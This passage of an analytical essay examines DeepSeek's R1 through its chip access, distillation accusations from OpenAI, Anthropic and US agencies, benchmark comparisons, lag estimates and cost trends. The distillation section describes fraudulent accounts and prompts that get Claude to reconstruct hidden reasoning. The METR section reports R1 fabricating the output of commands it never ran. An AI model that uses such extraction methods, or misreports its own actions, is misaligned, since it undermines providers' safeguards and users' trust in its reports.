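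The chip estimate contradicts the popular picture of DeepSeek more than it contradicts the company's own accounts. In January 2025 DeepSeek looked like a small company with a few thousand second-rate chips. SemiAnalysis described about 150 employees, pay offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates, and job advertisements that promised access to tens of thousands of chips without usage limits. Researchers with that access can test ideas whenever they like, and a table of final runs doesn't include the chips used for those tests. Amodei wrote that American companies, like DeepSeek, have far more chips than they use on their headline models, and that the rest go to research and to models that aren't ready for release.

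### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it declined to give details (AIN, 2025). In a more cautious statement, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share information as it learned more. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was also looking into whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI data.

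DeepSeek has conceded one version of the claim. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3's base model may have learned from them indirectly. It adds that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pretraining, when developers usually use their best data. Any company that trains on recent web pages takes in some of this text, so the concession does little to distinguish DeepSeek from its American competitors.

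DeepSeek says the data for V3's base model ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that is right, the stray answers in the data came from older chatbots, not from the reasoning model that R1 later matched.

Still, R1 depended heavily on the quality of its base model. Reinforcement learning can only reward a right answer if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 93% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, fewer than 2% of groups will contain a success. When all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly explained that training moves the correct answer from somewhere among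 the model's likely guesses to the top. The article also raised the possibility that V3 was good at guessing partly because its data included outputs from other companies' models, though nobody has measured how much they helped.

The more serious accusation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning it had deliberately collected from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the denial was true. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

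R1-Zero is the best evidence on DeepSeek's side. It had no worked examples to copy and still scored 77.9% on the mathematics competition, against 79.8% for the finished R1. On graduate-level science questions, it scored higher than R1, with 75.8% against 71.5%. So copied reasoning could not have added much to these scores. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, so a customer who wanted to copy it would have had to work from the final answers or find a way to make the model write out its reasoning again.

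DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, though. R1 also learned from examples of writing, translation and factual answers, some of which came from V3's post-training data. Those later training stages made the model much better at giving answers people like. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI model judges which answer is better, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. Copying from a polished American chatbot would have been most useful in those stages. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek had not fully explained what data it used to turn V3 into R1.

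SemiAnalysis also believed that part of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, and did not say which part.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China. Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, described the memo as a warning about how DeepSeek was training the next generation of R1. OpenAI accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of disguising them. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, likewise emphasised that the alleged copying had continued over the year after R1, so this is mostly evidence about R1's successors.

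Eleven days later, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1%. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers.

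Some of the prompts had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid topics that China censors. A third kind asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This gets around a hidden chain of thought, which weakens the argument that nobody could have copied o1's reasoning.

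A hundred and fifty thousand exchanges is far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but it isn't a trivial number for fine-tuning, since R1's whole fine-tuning set was only about five times that size. Anthropic did not link the exchanges to R1. It gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and named no DeepSeek model. In January 2025 Amodei had taken no position on the reports of distillation and had accepted DeepSeek's account of its training.

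Others were less careful about which model the evidence concerned. Just Security, a website on law and national security, said the February disclosures made it clear that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true, but an account of what DeepSeek did in 2025 cannot establish how it trained a model released that January. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee on China as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. Using external data is not the same as distilling a competitor's model, and the data that *DeepSeek-R1* describes came from public sources, human annotators and DeepSeek's own models.

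The US government made the accusation directly in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organised distillation campaigns "since at least 2024" to train both R1 and V3, targeting reasoning among other abilities. They named six Chinese companies, said these had together extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

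| Accuser | Date | Allegation against DeepSeek | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2025 | It may have distilled OpenAI's models | DeepSeek's chatbot, without specifics |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | It kept extracting outputs and disguised the activity | Mainly R1's successors |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | More than 150,000 exchanges through fraudulent accounts | None named |
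| NSA, CISA and FBI | September 2026 | Organised campaigns since at least 2024 | V3 and R1 |

The agencies may have seen evidence that companies cannot collect. But their summary gives only a combined total for the six companies, so it doesn't show how much text went into R1 or what difference that text made. The agencies' account and DeepSeek's could also both be true. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that denial doesn't cover using Claude or Gemini, or using American models to grade answers or write other kinds of examples. If the agencies mean that OpenAI's reasoning went into R1, one of the two accounts is false.

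China's government rejected the advisory without discussing R1's training. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed Chinese progress to technological self-reliance, and that the ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. The spokesperson is right about distillation in general, and both Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge that it has legitimate uses, but the dispute is about taking outputs from a competitor that forbids it.

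### What distillation would change about the cost

Even if the agencies are right, the $6 million figure still holds as the cost of the final training run. About nine-tenths of it went to pretraining, which used data from web pages and e-books. The outputs from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost about $12,000. This estimate assumes that each exchange produced about 5,400 tokens, the average length of an example in R1's fine-tuning set, and that DeepSeek paid the $15 per million tokens that Taboga lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

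Distillation would lower development costs, because a company that can collect good answers from a stronger model needs fewer annotators and runs fewer failed experiments. The agencies wrote that it significantly shortens development and reduces spending, but did not estimate by how much. The saving on R1's reasoning was probably limited, since R1-Zero learned to reason without examples, in training that cost about $202,000. The saving could have been larger for the conversational skills that R1-Zero lacked.

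American companies distil models too, usually their own. Anthropic wrote that leading laboratories routinely do this to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The final-run cost of such a version leaves out the cost of training the larger model, although that cost appears elsewhere in the company's accounts. If DeepSeek distilled GPT or Claude, its figure also leaves out the cost of training them, and because its competitors paid that cost, even a complete record of DeepSeek's spending would understate what it took to produce R1.

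## Which models R1 matched, and how old they were

Whatever R1 cost, the argument that the American lead had vanished also depends on R1 having been as good as the best American models. The main evidence that it was is a table in *DeepSeek-R1* comparing it with o1 and four other models.

### DeepSeek's own comparison

DeepSeek had o1 scores for ten of the *benchmarks* (standard tests) in its table.

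| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for American high-school students | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | A broader set of competition mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, with a rating like a chess player's | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 92.2% | 90.2% |
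| MMLU | Multiple-choice general knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in existing software | 49.2% | 48.9% |

Epoch AI counted 11 results reported for both R1 and o1, and found that o1 had won six. Codeforces appears twice in that count because DeepSeek listed both a rating and a percentile. If Codeforces is counted once, each model won five tests.

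An even split of benchmark wins makes R1 and o1 look closer than they were, because R1's wins were all narrow and some of o1's were larger. R1's largest lead was 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench. Its lead on AIME 2024 was less than a fifth of one question, and its lead on SWE-bench Verified was one or two tasks out of 500. o1 led by 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond, 8.4 on Aider and 16.9 on SimpleQA.

The SimpleQA gap probably comes from the base model. A model learns most obscure facts in pretraining, and rewarding it for correct mathematics adds few more. V3 scored 24.9% on this test, so R1's extra training added only about five points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was eight months old and had no comparable training in reasoning, scored 38.2%. R1 also scored below an older American model on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 50.8%.

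DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists o1 at 74.4% on AIME 2024 and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's table lists it at 79.2% and 75.7%. The lower AIME score dates from September 2024, and the higher one belongs to the version OpenAI released in December. The 4.8-point difference between them is eight times R1's AIME margin over the December version.

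Companies also choose which results to publish. For this reason, Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, though it thought the two models were comparable for most uses. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had left out the benchmarks where R1 did not lead. That is wrong, since the table includes several tests that R1 lost, one of them badly.

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions. DeepSeek deleted training texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but admitted that paraphrases could have slipped through. It later tested R1 and o1 on AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%, a difference of less than one question out of 15. V3 solved 22%. So R1's mathematical ability was real and very close to o1's.

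### What outsiders found

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model, Gemini-Exp-1206, in a ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This is good evidence that users liked R1's answers as much as any other model's, but weaker evidence about its performance on problems that are too hard for voters to check.

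Five days later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that most people find easy and that a model can't solve from memory alone. R1 solved 15.8% of them. o1 solved 20.5% at its lowest effort setting, 31% at the middle one and 35% at the highest.

ARC Prize described R1 as competitive with o1, which is fair for o1's lowest setting, where the two models wrote similar amounts of text. But at its highest setting, o1 wrote nearly four times as much as R1, which had no such setting, and solved more than twice as many puzzles. R1 cost less, at about $0.38 per solved puzzle, compared with about $3.74 for o1 at its highest setting.

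The most demanding outside evaluation was METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, published on 5 March 2025. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work as *agents*, carrying out tasks over many steps by running commands on a computer. It tested R1 on 76 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. METR had paid skilled people to do most of these tasks, which took them between five minutes and eight hours each.

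At each step R1 wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It then scored every command twice, and the software ran the one with the highest average score. An attempt could last ten hours and use 8 million tokens. METR then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs for the task, and used it to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

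For R1 that length was about 35 minutes, slightly longer than o1-preview's and much shorter than that of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version Anthropic released in October 2024. V3's was about 33 minutes, so reinforcement learning had added only two minutes on METR's tasks, although it had roughly doubled V3's score on AIME 2024.

R1 did worse still on six open-ended problems in AI research. With 16 hours per problem, it performed at the 28th percentile of human experts, about as well as o1 did in one hour. METR judged it comparable to GPT-4o.

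DeepSeek's paper helps to explain these results. DeepSeek had used little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because they take a long time to check, which slows the training. R1 also couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. METR's staff saw R1 make up the output of commands it had never run, issue several commands when they had asked for one, and repeatedly fail to fix its own code.

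The 35-minute figure may understate what R1 could do. METR put only moderate effort into finding the best prompts and software for R1, and less than a week of such work had improved its results on a set of practice tasks. METR also suspected that some basic training in agent work, which DeepSeek had not given R1, would help a lot. But as released, o1 and Claude were better at this kind of work.

R1 therefore matched o1 on short problems with definite answers, the kind DeepSeek had trained it on. OpenAI had also advertised o1 for mathematics and programming contests, so comparing the two models on them was reasonable. But a claim about the best American models covers much more than contests, and R1 trailed on factual recall and long tasks.

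### The models missing from the table

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* listed the scores OpenAI presented that day, and ARC Prize tested o3 on its puzzles.

| Test | R1 | o1 | o3 as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 | 2,727 |
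| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 15.8% | 20.5–35% | 75.7–87.5% |

o3 also solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions on which the previous best score was about 2%, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

These results should be discounted somewhat. ARC Prize disclosed in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and that nobody had yet tested a version without that training. The 87.5% score took 172 times as much computing as the 75.7% score and, at prices ARC Prize applied later, cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was also a different version from the one it had announced.

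Even so, the released version of o3 was clearly better than R1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, o3 scores 146.8 and R1 scores 139.3. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, 144.5 to 148.8 for o3 and 136.9 to 141.2 for R1, do not overlap. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, which came out 11 days after R1, scores 141.0, too close to R1's score to say with confidence which model is better.

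DeepSeek's table also leaves out o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1 that OpenAI was already selling to subscribers. The day after R1's release, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he kept hearing o1-pro was the best model for many harder problems, though he had not tried it. He thought R1 was "in the ballpark" of o1, but that establishing how close they were would take a lot of work. If he had to choose, he would pick OpenAI's model, partly because he thought the company had less reason to chase benchmark scores at the expense of usefulness.

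Google released two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month apart, and only the second rivalled R1. The December 2024 version scored 35.5% on AIME 2024 and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, far below R1. The second version came out on 21 January (9to5Google, 2025), one day after R1. It scored 73.3% on AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than R1 in mathematics and better in science. SemiAnalysis argued that the excitement over R1 was overdone because Google had released a cheaper and equally good reasoning model a month earlier, but the model released then was the weaker December version.

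Google's January model was free to use, showed its reasoning as R1 did, and took first place in Chatbot Arena, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*. But it scores 135, below R1, on the broader measure in Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Exp*. So SemiAnalysis was right that Google could build a comparable model, but wrong that it had already released one. China's Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day as R1. Several companies were reaching o1's level at about the same time because the method was so new.

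### How far behind R1 was

A *lag* is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a follower reaching it. R1's lag ranges from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on the starting date used.

| Count from | Date | Lag | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 days | How quickly could DeepSeek reproduce something OpenAI had shown to be possible? |
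| Release of the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 days | How long did customers have no alternative to o1? |
| Base models as good as V3 | First half of 2024 | About 6 to 10 months | How far behind was DeepSeek at building models in general? |
| Best unreleased model | Unknown | Unknown | Which country had the most capable AI? |

The 130-day figure is the best measure of how fast DeepSeek copied an advance. OpenAI released only a preview of o1 in September, but it published the full model's scores the same day, so competitors knew from then on what large-scale reinforcement learning could do. But DeepSeek had already published its GRPO training method, so the work behind R1 took longer than 130 days.

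METR's tests show a similar gap on agent tasks. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, released on 12 September, and much worse than the Claude model released on 22 October. American companies had therefore passed R1's level between those dates, which puts R1 between 90 and 130 days behind. METR gave a longer gap, describing R1 as level with the best models "from 7 months ago", partly because it was counting back from its own report in March. Even then, o1-preview was less than six months old.

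The 46-day figure matters most for business, because OpenAI could charge a high price for o1 only until someone offered a substitute. It is a poor measure of technical ability because it depends on when OpenAI chose to release its model. If OpenAI had held o1 back until February, R1 would have come out first, even though neither company would have been better or worse at building models. The lag is even shorter, at 34 days, when counted from 17 December, when OpenAI released the version of o1 in DeepSeek's table.

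Comparing base models gives a longer lag. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay of late January 2025, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. He concluded that V3 was close in performance to American models "7-10 months older", but that Sonnet was still notably ahead, especially at real-world coding.

Amodei had an interest in making a competitor look slow, but people outside Anthropic reached similar estimates. Epoch AI guessed from V3 that DeepSeek was about six months behind. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found V3 about as good at autonomous tasks as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, six months before V3. Amodei's estimate differs from METR's partly because he counted from when companies trained their models, while METR's comparison uses release dates. Anthropic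 finished training Sonnet some time before releasing it.

The base-model lag is the most useful one for judging whether DeepSeek could keep up, because pretraining took more than nine-tenths of the computing in R1's final runs and a weak base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. A company could be four months behind on reasoning, which everyone had only just started working on, and considerably further behind on pretraining, which was older and took far more computing.

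This lag also fits best with broad measures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. By that measure, no Chinese model, including R1, came within 46 days of the frontier.

Nobody outside the companies can work out how far R1 lagged behind the best unreleased model. R1 had not reached o3's level, so on the day of its release outsiders could say only that it was more than a month behind and that the gap was still growing. OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it, and Google and Anthropic may have had strong models that they had not announced. DeepSeek may also have had something better than R1. But this is the comparison that matters for national security, since a government could in principle use a model that no customer can buy.

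### Why a lag of a few months still surprised people

Many people had expected China to be much further behind. In the week of R1's release, Porat still put the American lead in models at more than a year, but every lag that anyone could calculate for R1 was shorter. SemiAnalysis, which thought the public was overreacting, still called DeepSeek's speed in catching up on reasoning "objectively impressive", and more so because the company had fewer resources.

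There is also a reasonable case that R1 briefly caught up with the best American models. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, R1 matched the top American system in February 2025. This presumably refers to released models, since OpenAI did not release o3 until April. R1's shared first place in Chatbot Arena makes the claim plausible, but METR's results show that it doesn't hold for every kind of task.

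A person choosing a model in January 2025 had good reason to ignore o3, because OpenAI had published its scores but did not release it to customers until 16 April, nearly three months after R1's release. Anyone with enough hardware could download and run R1 as soon as it came out, and DeepSeek could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

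## Whether R1's training cost and price broke the existing trend

R1 matched a level that American models had reached some months before, and reaching any given level gets cheaper every year. Whether DeepSeek did something unusual therefore depends on how its costs compare with the expected cost of such a model by the end of 2024, not with what American companies had paid a year earlier. OpenAI has not published o1's training cost, so nobody can make this comparison for R1's reinforcement learning. The argument is about V3, the base model, which took more than nine-tenths of the computing.

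### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better chips let a dollar buy about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and that better training methods make each unit of computing go about 3 times as far. Together, these cut the cost of training by a factor of nearly 4 each year, so a training run that costs $40 million one year should cost about $10 million the next. Over *t* years the cost falls by a factor of about 4^*t*, so over nine months it falls by a factor of 4^0.75, or about 2.8.

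Amodei calls the effect of a single improvement a *compute multiplier*. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He wrote that leading AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. The gains compound, so three multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 combine to about 3.5.

The yearly rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a factor of 2 to 6 for software. In February 2026 Anson Ho collected the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Two were his own, a factor of 3 from a 2024 study and a factor of 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability. His latest best guess was a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

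Studies that tried to isolate the effect of algorithms gave lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments on small models, and Ho converted the results to about 2.2× a year for large ones. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, got 1.6× with data and model size held fixed. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its data gave 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging method, and its overall guess was 20×.

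| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and size fixed | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.3× |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4× | 2.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 3.8× |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10× | 5.6× |
| MIRI's best guess, 2025 | 20× | 9.5× |

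The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used, which leaves only a handful of models to compare. With so few, comparing a single pair can give an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The more likely explanation is that Grok 4 was an inefficient model to measure from.

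The estimates also measure different things. Some count gains from better training data, including text written by a stronger model, but leave out the computing used to create that model. MIRI's figure is for *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the cost of matching a level of performance falls once someone has reached it. V3 was itself catching up, so a high rate is arguably the right benchmark. But MIRI's data run from 2023 to 2025, so DeepSeek's own models may have raised the rate.

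### Amodei's calculation

Amodei used his rate of 4 a year to argue that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". His reasoning went like this:

1. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, in late January 2025.
2. At 4× a year, an equally good model should by then cost about 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by about 2× on the *scaling curve*, the relation between what a developer spends on training and how good the model is. In other words, Anthropic could have reached V3's level with half of Sonnet's budget.
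4. Multiplying the two gives a model 6 to 8 times cheaper. Amodei used 8.
5. Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" and V3 $5.6 million, a gap of no more than about 8.

Amodei's comparison of V3's cost with the trend is hard to check because he would not say exactly what Sonnet cost to train. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was 8 times cheaper, which was on trend by his reckoning. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was less than 4 times cheaper, and DeepSeek did worse than the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper, and DeepSeek did slightly better than the trend.

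Amodei's dates slightly favor his own argument. He counted up to the day he was writing, but DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, and elsewhere in the essay he put the age difference between the models at 7 to 10 months. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling that gives 4.5 to 6.3, not 8.

The factor of 2 for quality is a guess, which Amodei called "quite generous" to DeepSeek. Others would have set it lower. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, judged that V3 performed comparably to Sonnet on benchmarks, and METR found it about as good as the original Sonnet at autonomous tasks. If the two models were equal, the trend predicts a 2.2- to 3.2-fold saving, and V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than $18 million. Amodei thought Sonnet was far better at real-world coding and at conversation, which benchmarks may miss, but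 he admitted that a single curve is a crude way to compare models with different strengths.

The conclusion depends even more on how fast training costs were already falling. If they were falling by a factor of 1.7 a year, V3 beat the trend, even after applying Amodei's factor of 2 for its weaker performance. If they were falling by a factor of 10 a year, a model trained 7 to 10 months after Sonnet, with the same adjustment for performance, should have cost 8 to 14 times less to train than Sonnet did, and V3 probably didn't achieve that reduction.

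Amodei ran a competitor, but GPT-4 allows a rough check that doesn't depend on his company's figures. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 21 months before V3. If training costs fell by a factor of 4 each year, GPT-4 should have cost about 11 times as much as an equally good model released when V3 was. By the AI Index's estimate of $79 million, it cost 14 times as much as V3. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, and further ahead if GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, as Altman indicated.

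### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

The same method gives a very different answer for Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, in July 2024. V3 took about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours. At a fourfold saving per year, five months should bring a 1.8-fold saving. For an 11-fold saving to be normal, the yearly rate would have to be more than 300-fold. Karpathy thought V3 also looked like the stronger model, which would make the real saving larger still.

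Release dates understate the time between the two training runs. Meta's training data end in December 2023, and the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours would take about 80 days on 16,000 chips, so Meta may have trained its model as much as nine months before DeepSeek trained V3. Even with a nine-month gap, the rate would have to be about 25-fold a year, higher than any rate in the table above.

But Llama 3.1 405B was an expensive baseline, as Grok 4 was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a *dense* design, which uses all the parameters on every token, to keep training as stable as possible. The elevenfold saving is therefore due partly to Meta's cautious design choice and partly to DeepSeek's skill.

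The size of V3's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 7 million GPU-hours of training for Meta's smaller model, only 2.5 times as many as V3 took. Epoch AI noted that the 70-billion-parameter Llama models perform significantly worse than V3 despite using about twice the computing, and attributed this to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data. V3 therefore beat the trend in this comparison too, but most of the gain is in quality, which is harder to quantify.

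| Model compared with V3 | Months earlier | Saving expected at 4× a year | Actual saving | V3's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 11× | 14× in dollars | Better |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–10 | 2.2–3.2× | 4–9× in dollars, if Sonnet cost $20–50 million | Similar or worse |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 1.8× | 11× in GPU-hours | Better |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 1.8× | 2.5× in GPU-hours | Much better |

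V3 was a leap compared with the best open-weight models from Meta, but roughly what one would expect, or moderately better, compared with the leading closed models. The comparison with Sonnet, a closed model, is more relevant to the claim that the American lead had vanished, since companies like Anthropic and OpenAI held that lead. It is also less certain, because those companies, unlike Meta, did not publish their figures.

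### Where the saving came from

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needed about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that Llama 3.1 405B did. The saving over smaller dense models was much less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, reports that training took 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, a saving of about a third.

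DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were usual. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and Nvidia's chips can process them about twice as fast, but the rounding errors can spoil a long training run. DeepSeek first tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found that it reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25%.

DeepSeek got about as much work from each chip as Meta did, even with 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing each model's total operations by its GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both. The 8-bit arithmetic probably only made up for the time that a mixture-of-experts model loses in sending data between chips. DeepSeek also reduced that loss by spreading the experts over eight groups of chips and letting each token use experts in at most four of them, so that a token crossed the slower network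 at most four times instead of eight.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that no open large model before V3 had used 8-bit training. SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American companies had been doing it for some time. If both are right, the technique was new only among open large models, which would help explain why V3 looks so much better next to Llama than next to Sonnet.

The GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 can be explained without an undisclosed trick. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) used standard training formulas and V3's published dimensions to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. He concluded that V3 follows the usual scaling laws. His formulas don't predict a model's quality, however, so they cannot explain how DeepSeek got such a good model from that much computing.

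### Why R1 was so much cheaper to use than o1

R1's price broke the existing trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and late 2025, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For the best-performing models on a test of graduate-level science, it fell by a factor of 31 a year. At those rates, the price would have fallen by a factor of 1.8 to 3.4 over the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, a factor of 27.

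People offered three explanations at the time for the price gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek: OpenAI was charging far more than its costs, DeepSeek was charging too little, or R1 was cheaper to run. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's markup explained most of the gap. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share.

DeepSeek answered on 1 March 2025 by publishing the cost of serving V3 and R1 over 24 hours. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, which cost $87,072 at $2 per GPU-hour. The servers received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. More than half of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, which saved a lot of computation.

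Dividing the day's entire bill by the number of output tokens gives about $0.52 per million, less than a quarter of R1's output price. If every token had been billed at R1's prices, the day's revenue would have been $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The "545%" profit margin in the headlines comes from this figure. DeepSeek called the margin theoretical and said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*. The app and website were free, V3 was priced lower than R1, and customers got discounts at night.

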